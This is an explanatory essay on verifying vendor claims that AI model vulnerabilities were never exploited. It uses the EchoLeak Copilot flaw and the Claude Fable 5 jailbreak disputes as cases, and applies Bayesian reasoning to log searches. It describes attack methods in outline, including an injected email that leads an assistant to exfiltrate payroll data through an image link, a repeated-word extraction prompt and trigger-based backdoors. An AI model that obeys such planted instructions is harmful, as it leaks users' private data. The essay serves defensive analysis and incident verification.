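# Verifying claims that an AI vulnerability was never exploited in the wild

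## What does a vendor mean by "not exploited in the wild"?

When a company discloses a security flaw in its product, it often says whether anyone exploited the flaw "in the wild" before the fix arrived. Exploitation in the wild means that somebody used the flaw against real targets or did real harm with it, as opposed to a researcher showing that it works. Customers use this statement to decide whether they can just apply the fix or must also find out what an attacker got. Vendors of AI models and assistants now make similar statements about weaknesses in the models themselves. Outsiders can rarely check them, because usually only the vendor has the records of what people sent to the system and what came back.

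### Flaws in models and bugs in code

A model-level flaw is a weakness in how an AI model, or the safeguards around it, responds to input. One common form is the jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and prompts the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email, page or file, and the AI system reads and follows them against the user's interest.

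An ordinary software bug sits in particular lines of code. A programmer corrects those lines and ships a new version, and anyone can then tell a vulnerable copy from a repaired one. Models can't be repaired this way, for a reason David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. SQL injection is an old flaw in websites that lets a visitor's text run as a database command. Programmers learned to prevent it by making the database keep commands and data apart. A large language model has no such separation, because it receives all its text as one sequence and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), regardless of who wrote the text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", and warns against filters for known bad phrases because an attacker can keep rewording.

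When a vendor "fixes" a model-level flaw, it has often only made the flaw harder to use, so the exposure window (the time from when someone could first use the flaw until the fix) has no clear end. Past use is also hard to find in old records because there is no single string to search for.

Outsiders such as security startups, hobbyists who post their jailbreaks on X, other technology companies, and government bodies find many of these flaws. One such body, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. But outsiders may have no channel for reporting a flaw to the vendor. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reviewed the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly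 mentioned AI-related risks.

Jailbreaks are harder to report than most flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that most of those routes required a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of one model, Fable 5, does not require one. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, included screenshots, and got an automated reply.

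### Where a demonstration ends and exploitation begins

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, so it had to define what counts as use. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* excludes scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and proof-of-concept code from "active exploitation". It includes failed attempts, even against a decoy, because the attacker meant to succeed and actually tried.

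That much carries over to AI well enough, but not CISA's formal definition, which requires reliable evidence that someone executed malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. A jailbreaker typically runs no malicious code on the vendor's system. They send messages from an account, as every customer does, and any harm comes later and elsewhere, when they use the model's output. A vendor that applied CISA's wording literally could truthfully report that almost no jailbreak had ever been exploited. Indirect prompt injection fits the definition better because it has a victim and an act the victim did not authorise, although the "code" is ordinary prose.

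Loose wording can also make a research demonstration sound like an attack in the wild. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is subtitled "The First Real-World Zero-Click Prompt Injection Exploit". The product was in commercial use, but the exploit was a demonstration by researchers.

### Four statements that sound alike

Vendors have several ways of saying that a flaw did no damage, and readers tend to hear all of them as the strongest one.

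| Statement | What it is about | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| "It was not exploited" | Everything that happened in the exposure window | A single case, whether or not anybody noticed it |
| "We searched and found no evidence" | A search and its result | No search took place, or it turned up a case |
| "We are not aware of any" | What the speaker knows | Someone at the company knew of a case |
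| "Nobody has reported any to us" | Messages the company received | A report of a case in its inbox |

A company that has never checked its logs can truthfully say that it is not aware of any exploitation and that nobody has reported any. Only "it was not exploited" is a claim about what attackers did. A company can responsibly make that claim only if it has searched for exploitation and has some reason to think the search would have found it.

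The word "searched" matters here, and vendors often leave it out. Bob Lord complained about this in Rapid7's *The Absence of Evidence in Breaches* (2015). Lord pointed out that a team can report "no evidence" after sifting through a mass of data that points to a low probability of access, or because it collects no data and has no idea what happened. Lord wanted to read "We have evidence that there was no compromise" instead, but admitted that the sentence is unlikely to appear. A vendor that says "no evidence" without mentioning a search is claiming only that it is not aware of any.

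"Nobody has reported any to us" is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people are likely to report exploitation. An account holder who exploits a jailbreak is unlikely to report it, and the victim of a prompt injection may never notice it. Researchers do send reports, but mostly of their own demonstrations, which do not count as exploitation. Missing reporting channels and non-disclosure agreements reduce reports further, so a vendor may receive none despite a good deal of misuse. Some misuse of this kind does occur. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking.

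A flat denial can also be wrong. In 2023 the software maker Fortra told corporate customers that a ransomware attack on its systems had not touched their data. Two of them learned that it had when they received ransom demands, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by Dissent (2023) in *Fortra told breached companies their data was safe*. Extortionists eventually reveal a theft because they want to be paid. Someone who secretly reads a company's email through its AI assistant has no such reason to reveal it, so a mistaken denial about an AI flaw could go uncorrected for years.

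### EchoLeak: a denial inside a thank-you

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the startup Aim Security, found that an outsider could make it leak internal data by emailing the user, who didn't have to click anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the industry's system for numbering flaws, and Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

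Goldman's (2025) *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* reports the timeline given by Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss. Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft, which attempted a fix in April and found further security issues related to the flaw in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* also dates the final patch to May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11. Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss thought the delay was very long for a flaw of this kind. The exposure window therefore covers several months in early 2025, plus however long the flaw had existed before Aim found it.

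Microsoft's spokesperson thanked Aim for reporting the issue "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". This also claims that no customer was impacted before the fix, but "impacted" is narrower than "exploited". If an attacker had sent such an email and Copilot had ignored it, that would count as an attempted exploitation under CISA's rules, and Microsoft's sentence would still be true.

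The copy of the formal advisory at exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists "Exploited" as "No" and rates the flaw "Exploitation Less Likely". The rating comes from an index that Microsoft defines publicly. Its top value, "Exploitation Detected", means that Microsoft "is aware of an instance" of exploitation. If the "Exploited" field follows the same usage, "No" means that Microsoft was not aware of any. Microsoft doesn't update index ratings when new information arrives in later months, because it reasons that customers have already decided what to patch. The rating therefore still reflects Microsoft's assessment from June 2025.

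Neither the spokesperson's sentence nor the advisory mentions a search for exploitation. The advisory's assurance that Microsoft has "fully mitigated" the flaw is stock text that recurs word for word in *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft's advisory for a later Copilot flaw. Microsoft may well have searched, since it runs the service and knew about the flaw for months. If it did, it left out the evidence that would have persuaded a sceptic.

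The claim then changed as others passed it on:

- The FAQ in Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* tells readers that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected", and in the next sentence that their organisation was very likely at risk until recently.
- SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* attributes to Microsoft's disclosure the claim that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.
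- Windows Central has Microsoft stating that bad actors did not access sensitive user data, which is more specific than anything in the spokesperson's sentence.
- TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* retreats to "no known cases".
- CISA entered "Exploitation: none" on June 14, three days after publication, in the record that GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) displays.

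Microsoft is the only publicly identified source for these five statements, though a reader might take them for five separate confirmations. Aim, SC Media and Windows Central all cite Microsoft, while TechSpot and CISA's entry cite no source.

The meaning of "no evidence of exploitation" depends as much on who says it as on the wording. In 2026 researchers disclosed CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), a set of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. They had reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them in August 2026. The Hacker News reports that the researchers found no evidence of exploitation in the wild. Outside researchers do not normally have Microsoft's records of other people's Copilot sessions, so their statement can cover only what was visible from outside the company.

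### Claude Fable 5: from the logs to the inbox

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners and added classifiers to Fable 5, the public version. These are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Two disputes followed within the week, each over a different technique.

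The first began when a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots and announced that Fable 5's restrictions had been bypassed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply. The company said it had examined the examples, found that some did not come from Fable 5, and judged that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. It added that a wider review of recent usage had found no evidence of anyone circumventing the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content.

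This is a "we searched" statement, which makes it stronger evidence than anything Microsoft published about EchoLeak. But SecurityWeek paraphrases it, so the exact words are unknown. It gives no dates for "recent usage", no number of conversations, and no description of how the reviewers searched. The word "successfully" excludes attempts, which CISA would count, and "genuinely dangerous" leaves the decisive judgement to Anthropic.

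The second dispute had far larger consequences. Amazon researchers had written a report on another way past Fable 5's safeguards, which got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took the report to administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. By Friday evening the government had placed both models under export controls. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut the models off for everyone.

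Anthropic responded the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that it had "not even received a disclosure" of a concerning non-universal jailbreak that led to a harmful result. (A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and Anthropic said that no tester had found one.) This claim is about the reports Anthropic received. The statement does not mention the usage review, although it does refer to Anthropic's monitoring and to its practice of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks.

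Within one week, Anthropic made two claims about the same model. The claim it gave a trade publication was about its logs, while in its public statement it made a weaker claim about its correspondence. The two do not conflict, and there are innocent explanations for the difference. The review was a response to Pliny's posts and may have ended before Anthropic saw Amazon's report, and the company wrote its public statement within hours of a government order. But Anthropic has not said that the review covered the Amazon technique, so we can't assume it did.

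Anthropic could have said so on June 30, when the government lifted the controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that a new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. The post does not say whether anyone searched the usage of June 9 to 12 for the technique, although it lists "retroactively analyzing patterns of misuse" among Fable 5's general defences, so Anthropic had some means of looking back. The blocking rate applies only to requests that the new classifier screens, so it is not evidence of what users got from the model in that period.

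### How the definition can settle the answer

How much that silence matters depends on what one thinks a search should have looked for. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities such as developing bioweapons or mounting sophisticated cyberattacks. Getting the model past its conversational refusals or extracting facts that anyone can look up does not qualify. On its later draft severity scale, Anthropic similarly rates a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools as only "Informational".

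Others used a wider definition. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", without testing whether the output was useful to a criminal. Officials who had seen the Amazon report spoke of a national security threat. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the same report after Anthropic shared it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask and that the model had done its job.

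Suppose a reviewer finds two users in the logs. One talked Fable 5 into explaining something available in any library. The other got it to point out a vulnerability that weaker models would also have found, then used that vulnerability to break into a company. The safeguards failed both times by Schneier's standard. Only the break-in counts as exploitation under the spirit of CISA's rules, because it had a real target. Anthropic's definition excludes the library case and may also exclude the break-in, since the attacker gained nothing that other models could not supply. In that case, the vendor could report that it had found no successful circumvention even though its logs showed the break-in.

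The narrow definition is defensible because users can sometimes coax nearly any language model past its safeguards. If every such case counted, every vendor would have to report exploitation every day, and customers would learn nothing from the reports. But the vendor applies the test itself, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate how severe a jailbreak is. The test also departs from ordinary security practice, where a hole in a server counts as exploited even if the intruder could have used a different one. The result also depends on rival models. As they improve, a logged conversation that once counted as exploitation can stop counting.

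## How much does a search that finds nothing prove?

Suppose a vendor and its critics agree on what counts as exploitation, and the vendor searches its records and finds none. That result is strong evidence that no attack occurred if the search would almost certainly have caught one, but weak evidence if the search was very likely to miss it.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

A search that finds no exploitation is some evidence that none occurred, despite the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Before the search, your estimate of the chance that somebody exploited the flaw is an average of the estimates you would hold after finding a case and after finding nothing, weighted by how likely each result is. Finding a case would raise the estimate, so finding nothing has to lower it, if only slightly. An essay on the website Read the Sequences makes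 this argument and adds that the absence can be strong or very weak evidence, depending on how likely the cause was to leave a trace. Few animals fossilise, so a missing fossil is poor evidence that a species never lived.

The philosopher Elliott Sober defines the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, and notes that other measures would need other definitions. For a log search, the ratio compares the chance of finding nothing if somebody exploited the flaw with the chance of finding nothing if nobody did.

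In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that probabilities don't settle the matter, because researchers who study the deep past appeal to absent evidence even where they had no great expectation of finding any. Brewer considers these appeals warranted because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. By that reasoning, a vendor with patchy logs whose search found nothing would have a reason to find out what the missing logs contained. This seems a sensible use of a weak result, but it doesn't help a customer who needs some idea of the remaining risk to decide today whether to look for stolen data.

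### The remaining probability of exploitation

Three quantities determine the remaining risk for a single exploitation event:

- *p* is the prior, the probability before the search that the event happened.
- *c* is the coverage, the share of the relevant activity in the exposure window that the vendor recorded, still has and searched.
- *s* is the sensitivity, the probability that the search flags a case that is present in the records searched.

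The search catches the event only if the event is in the searched records and the search flags it, which has probability *cs*. It misses the event with probability 1 − *cs*. If investigators follow up every hit, so that no false alarm survives, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the event happened although the search found nothing:

p(1 − cs) / [p(1 − cs) + 1 − p]

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, a prior of 20% means that attackers exploited 200. A search with 50% coverage and 80% sensitivity detects exploitation of 80 of those and misses 120. The search therefore finds nothing for 920 flaws, of which 120, or about 13%, were exploited. With 95% coverage and 95% sensitivity, the search misses about 20 of the 200, and the probability that a flaw was exploited despite a clean search falls to about 2.4%.

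Veterinary scientists use the same calculation to estimate whether a disease is gone from a country. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, reports the complement, which is the probability that the infection is absent.

| Coverage | Sensitivity | *cs* | Left from a 5% prior | Left from a 20% prior | Left from a 50% prior |
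|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 3.1% | 13% | 38% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 8.9% |

A clean search multiplies the prior odds of exploitation by 1 − *cs*. Because coverage (*c*) and sensitivity (*s*) enter the formula only as a product, a strength in one can't make up for a serious weakness in the other. If half the records are missing, even a perfect search can only halve the odds. For example, a vendor that searches half its records with 80% sensitivity is left with a 13% probability of exploitation. Perfecting the search lowers that only to 11%, while running the same imperfect search over all the records lowers it to under 5%.

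Financial auditors reason similarly. PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), a standard from the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, treats audit risk as a function of the risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the risk that the auditor's procedures fail to detect it. The first is comparable to the prior and the second to 1 − *cs*. When misstatement is more likely, the auditor has to accept less detection risk. Likewise, under the formula, a vendor that wants to get the remaining probability down to 5% needs a *cs* of about 79% if the prior is 20%, and about 95% if the prior is 50%.

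### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

A vendor can tell from its logs how many days they cover, but not how sensitive its search is. To estimate sensitivity, it can run a seeded test, in which a tester plants known examples of exploitation among the records, the searchers run their usual search, and the tester counts how many of the planted examples they find.

Suppose the search finds all *n* planted cases. If its true sensitivity is *s* and it catches or misses each case independently, the chance of finding them all is s^n. The 95% lower bound on sensitivity is the value of *s* that makes this chance 5%, which is 0.05^(1/n). For 60 planted cases, the bound is about 95%. A search with lower sensitivity could still find all 60, but the chance of that is less than 5%.

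Quality engineers use the same calculation for product samples and call it the success-run theorem. Jose (2023) gives the standard example, in which 59 passes out of 59 allow 95% confidence that a process is at least 95% reliable. Finding four out of four planted cases gives a lower bound of only 47%, and ten out of ten gives 74%. To claim 99%, a vendor would have to plant 299 cases and find every one. One miss among 60 lowers the bound from 95% to about 92%.

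These bounds hold only for cases like the planted ones. Whoever writes the planted cases will tend to use attacks that the security team already knows, and the team probably built its search around the same attacks. Real attackers can keep rewording a prompt injection. If half of real attacks are of a kind that the search can't recognise at all, a search with a measured sensitivity of 95% would find only about 48% of real attacks. It would help if outsiders who have not seen the search wrote the planted cases, but they too can include only attacks they have thought of. Real cases discovered in some other way make a better test, but a vendor rarely has many, and those may be unusually easy to notice.

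A seeded test also doesn't measure coverage, because the tester can plant cases only in records that exist. If a search has a sensitivity of 95% but half the records are gone, finding nothing lowers a 20% prior probability of exploitation only to about 12%.

### Random samples and the rule of three

People can also read a random sample of records. Unlike with an automated search, they can pick the records without knowing what the attack looks like, but random samples often miss rare events.

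*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule by the statistician Hanley to surgeons. If none of *n* patients had a certain complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. Surgeons who have done an operation many times without seeing the complication might otherwise conclude that it doesn't happen. The 3 comes from the same calculation as the seeded test. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *r*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is close to 3/*n*.

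Suppose a vendor has 500 million conversation records from the exposure window, and reviewers find no exploitation in a random sample of one million. The upper limit for the rate is three per million, so the full set could still contain up to about 1,500 cases. If the reviewers recognise only 80% of the cases they read, the limit rises to about 1,875. Even if a perfect review of 100 million records found nothing, the full set could still contain up to about 13 cases.

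The sample is nearly useless for ruling out a single event, such as one theft of a company's email. It covers one million of 500 million records, or 0.2%, so finding nothing leaves a 20% prior at 20.0%. Such a sample can still rule out mass abuse, which may be what a vendor most needs to know about a jailbreak that spread on social media.

The rule also requires a random sample. If reviewers read a million records from only the most recent week, or from one server, 3/*n* applies only to that week or server. The 1,500 are also records, which might come from 1,500 attackers or from one busy account.

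### Clustered cases and attackers who hide

The formula above is for one event. More events should make detection easier, since the search needs to catch only one to show exploitation happened. If attackers struck five times and the search had an independent 40% chance of catching each strike, it would miss all five only about 8% of the time. A clean result would then lower a 20% prior probability of exploitation to about 2%.

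But the five strikes may well not be independent. One attacker tends to use one account and one method, so the traces end up in the same place. If all five are in a single batch of records and the vendor searched only half of the batches, it misses all five if it skipped that batch. The remaining probability is then about 11%, hardly better than for a single strike. Anthropic made this kind of mistake when its first search of evaluation transcripts missed a set that contained another incident.

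Attackers can also choose where to leave their traces. A vendor that has logs for 90% of its traffic can put 90% into the formula only if attackers behave like everyone else. If half of them deliberately use the 10% that the vendor doesn't log, the logs hold 90% of the other half's activity and none of theirs, so the correct figure is 45%. This problem is worse for vendors than for vets or doctors, because a virus can't deliberately avoid surveillance.

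Polio surveillance in Nigeria is a good example of how such problems combine. Most polio infections cause no symptoms, so health authorities test children who suddenly become paralysed and also sample wastewater. Neither method found wild poliovirus type 1 anywhere in the country during the 23 months from August 2014 to June 2016. In *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) estimated that the two methods together had only a 5–9% chance per month of detecting infection at the low level they had set as a threshold. Starting from a 50% prior probability that Nigeria was free of the virus, they calculated that 23 months without a detection raised it to 85%.

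But in July 2016 the virus turned up in paralysed children in the north-eastern state of Borno, and its genes pointed to a long period of undetected spread. This doesn't refute the 85% estimate, since events with a 15% probability happen fairly often. An earlier model, which used data up to March 2015, did worse. It gave a probability of more than 99% that a case would appear by the end of 2015 if the virus was still around.

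The virus went undetected mostly because conflict had made parts of the north-east inaccessible. Reporting of paralysis still stayed well above target in the vast majority of districts, so the usual indicators of surveillance quality gave little warning. Nightingale and colleagues point out that inaccessibility can weaken both kinds of surveillance at once. Their model treats the two as independent, and they acknowledge that this could overstate the sensitivity of the whole system. An AI vendor faces the same risk if it screens live traffic with a classifier and later searches its logs with a similar one. An attack that got past the first classifier would probably get past the second, so a second clean result adds less evidence than an independent check would.

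Nigeria had an advantage that a vendor lacks, because a virus that survives keeps infecting people and each month brought another chance to catch it. By August 2020, the probability that the country was free of the virus had reached 98%. A theft that happened only once leaves no new traces, so searching the same logs again in the same way adds almost nothing, and old logs tend to disappear.

### Whose prior?

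The table of remaining probabilities shows how much the result depends on the prior probability of exploitation. After the same mediocre search, with 50% coverage and 80% sensitivity, a prior of 5% falls to 3% and a prior of 50% falls to 38%. Vendors have an interest in starting from the lower prior. There are reasonable ways to argue for one prior over another, since a jailbreak that thousands of people saw on X deserves a higher one than a flaw that one research team found and reported privately. But few vendors have published enough about past exploitation for anyone to estimate a prior from their track record.

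Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't settle the dispute. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper about events that are possible but have not yet appeared in the data, warns that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting advice, and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations. The paper recommends stating openly what one knows and building the prior from that. In the polio study, too, the prior substantially affected how quickly confidence grew. Nightingale and colleagues concede that a prior of 50% could be considered optimistic when the last positive test was only a month earlier.

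A vendor can avoid most of this disagreement by publishing the coverage and sensitivity of its search and letting readers choose their own prior. Given a *cs* of 40%, customers can update their estimates whether they thought exploitation likely or far-fetched, which they can't do from "no evidence of exploitation" alone.

The sensitivity in that figure should cover the whole process, including the reviewer's decision on whether a flagged conversation counts. If the search flags a break-in but a reviewer sets it aside because weaker models could have helped the intruder just as well, the final report won't count it, just as if the search had missed it.

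### Can anyone prove a negative?

A vendor might object that nobody can prove a negative. However many logs the vendor searches, a critic can always suggest another place where an attack might have left traces, so the vendor might ask why it should spend months on a search that can't end the argument.

In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales argues against the claim that negatives can't be proved. Logicians prove them routinely, and one can validly argue that unicorns never existed, because if they had, the fossil record would contain evidence of them, and it contains none. Hales answers doubts about the premises by pointing out that every argument needs premises, and that arguments from experience never give certainty, whether the conclusion is positive or negative. For example, people who had seen only white swans were confident that all swans were white until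 somebody found black ones in Australia.

The unicorn argument depends mainly on the premise that unicorns would have left evidence. For exploitation, the corresponding premise is that an attack would have shown up in the search, and coverage and sensitivity measure how far that is true. Some negative claims about logs can be proved. A vendor can establish that no stored record from March contains a particular web address by checking every record. The uncertainty arises when the vendor goes on to infer that nobody exploited the flaw.

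Epidemiologists who try to show that livestock are free of a disease faced this objection long ago. Absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, which is impossible, so they quantify the uncertainty instead (see the review of methods by Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024). European law has also changed its wording for classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. According to *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia to be recognised as having a negligible risk of classical scrapie*, the rules now refer to countries with "a negligible risk" instead of countries free of the disease, because freedom from it is so hard to demonstrate.

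Auditors promise "reasonable assurance", which IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026) defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance, because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". But ICAP, Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants, notes in its summary of the revised fraud standard that an audit's inherent limitations do not reduce the auditor's obligation to obtain persuasive evidence.

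So the objection defeats a flat "it was not exploited", but not a statement that gives a bound on the risk. The comparison with these professions is imperfect, though, because auditors and epidemiologists look for problems above a threshold. Auditors look for misstatements large enough to influence the people who rely on the accounts, and can ignore smaller ones. Epidemiologists choose a "design prevalence", the minimum level an infection would reach if it were present, and test whether they can exclude infection at that level. The Danish study made separate estimates for infection in fewer than 0.2% of herds and for a threshold ten times lower, which stood for complete absence. A threshold makes sense for a disease that spreads. Exploitation doesn't have to spread, and an attacker who wanted one company's email may have needed the flaw only once. To rule that out, a vendor needs a search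 with a high chance of catching a single event.

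## Which records would show exploitation, and who keeps them?

Investigators can find only exploitation that left a record, and the location of that record depends on the flaw. The vendor's logs may contain an entire jailbreak, while evidence of a prompt injection is split among the vendor, the customer and sometimes a website that neither controls. The available records also depend on what each party decided to log, and how long it decided to keep the logs, before it knew about the flaw.

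### What each kind of flaw leaves behind

| Flaw | Trace of its use | Who holds it | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Prompts and outputs, filter scores, account details | Vendor or cloud host | What the user did with the output |
| Indirect prompt injection | The planted text, the assistant's actions, data leaving the network | Vendor, customer and outside websites, each in part | The planted text, and a way to link the records |
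| Leakage between users | Server records of whose data went to which session | Vendor | Delivery records, since the chats look normal |
| Extraction of training data | Outputs that match training text | Vendor | A comparison with the training data |
| Planted backdoor | Changes to training data, and later prompts with the trigger | Vendor and its data suppliers | The trigger, and old training records |
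| Flaw in an open-weight model | Logs on the machine that runs the model | Whoever runs it, often the attacker | Nearly everything |
| Flaw in an on-device model | Traces on the phone or laptop | The device's owner, at most | Any central record |

A jailbreak is the easiest case for the vendor, because the attack is a conversation with its own system. But the log of that conversation can't show what happened next. If someone uses the output to break into a hospital, the hospital has the traces of the break-in, and those traces may not point to an AI model. The vendor also may not know who the user was. Many people reach a model through another company's app, in which case the vendor sees only that company's account, and the company has to work out which of its users wrote the prompt.

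In an indirect prompt injection, the user's prompt looks harmless ("summarise my inbox"), so investigators need to see what the assistant read. A planted email may still be in the customer's mailbox. A web page is harder to recover, because its owner can change it later or show the planted text only to AI visitors. If the assistant's log stores only the page's address, investigators can see that the assistant visited the page but not which instructions it read there. The stolen data ends up on the attacker's server, so the best evidence that any data left may be a firewall log. The customer has that log if the request came from the user's browser, and the vendor has it if the request came from the vendor's cloud.

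Data can leak between users without an attacker. In March 2023, a bug in a caching library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI found that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour period. The prompts of the people who saw the data would have looked normal. To find out who saw what, a vendor needs server records of which data it delivered to which session, because a chat log usually records only what the model wrote. Some of the recipients in 2023 posted screenshots, so outsiders had evidence too.

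Models can also reveal memorised training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, eventually stopped and began reproducing memorised text, including people's contact details. Such a strange prompt would stand out in a log, but other extraction methods may not, and a memorised phone number looks like any other. The surest way to recognise a leak is to compare the model's outputs with its training data. Normally only the vendor can do this, and only if it has kept both, while the people whose details were leaked have no record of it.

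A planted backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model, for example by adding poisoned examples to its training data. A secret phrase triggers it. Records of where the training data came from and who could change it might show the planting. That may have happened years before anybody notices, so a month of chat logs won't help. Later use would show up in prompts that contain the trigger, but investigators can't search for those prompts until somebody works out what the trigger is.

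The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has almost no records to search. It may be able to count downloads, but an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware has the only log and can switch it off. If the developer reports no evidence of exploitation, that report covers almost none of the model's use and barely changes the probability that the vulnerability was exploited.

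Models that run on a phone or laptop pose a similar problem, even though the vendor controls the software. According to Last Week in AI Security (2026), researchers at RSAC got past the filters of Apple's on-device model in 76% of 100 tests, and estimated that between 100,000 and one million people were using apps that the attack could affect. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC noted no evidence of exploitation in the wild. But an on-device model doesn't have to send its prompts to anybody, so it is hard to see what records RSAC could have checked beyond public reports of attacks.

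### What a useful log contains

Suppose an attacker sends an accountant an email with hidden instructions. They tell the accountant's AI assistant to find the payroll file and put the figures into the web address of an image. The next day, the accountant asks for a summary of new mail. The assistant reads the planted email, finds the file and writes an answer that contains the image link, and the accountant's browser tries to load the image from the attacker's server. To reconstruct this, an investigator would want several kinds of telemetry (automatic records of what a system did):

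- The prompt and output show an innocent request and an answer with an odd link in it.
- The list of retrieved documents, ideally with copies, shows that the assistant read the planted email and the payroll file for the same request.
- Tool calls, the commands through which a model operates other software, show that it searched for "payroll" although the accountant hadn't asked about pay.
- Outbound network requests show whether the browser contacted the attacker's server, and so whether the figures probably left the company.
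- Classifier scores and blocks show whether a filter noticed anything. They also preserve failed attempts, which CISA counts as exploitation.
- The version of the model and its safeguards shows whether a fix was in force at that moment, and lets the vendor replay the attack on the same system.

Records that link accounts to payment details matter more for jailbreaks. A person who spreads an attack over ten accounts may use the same credit card for several of them. Without those records, a reviewer sees what looks like ten people who each asked one suspicious question.

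No record in the list is enough by itself to show the theft. The output shows a link, but not whether the browser loaded it. The firewall log shows a request to an unfamiliar server, but such requests are common in any office. The investigator needs to connect the two records, preferably through an identifier that both systems attach to the same request. When the vendor holds one record and the customer holds the other, they may have to match the records by time.

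Different companies can also hold records of the same model's use, depending on how customers access it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic handles the retained data when a customer uses its newest models directly, but the data stays with Amazon or Google when the customer uses them through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Customers must still allow the cloud host to share it. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, blocks requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless they have turned on a setting called "provider_data_share". For models in Microsoft 365 Copilot that require retention, Microsoft tells customers that the model's provider, not Microsoft, controls how the data is stored. A vendor that says it searched "our logs" may therefore have left out a large part of the model's use, and readers can't tell unless it names the services it searched.

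### Thirty days

Even complete logs are of little use if the vendor deletes them before anyone learns of the flaw. Retention, or how long a vendor or customer keeps its records, has been the main dispute over AI logs in 2026. Many business customers had zero data retention, a contract term under which the vendor does not store their prompts and outputs after processing them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, it withdrew that option for both models and required 30 days of retention on every platform. Consumer plans didn't change, since Anthropic already kept those conversations.

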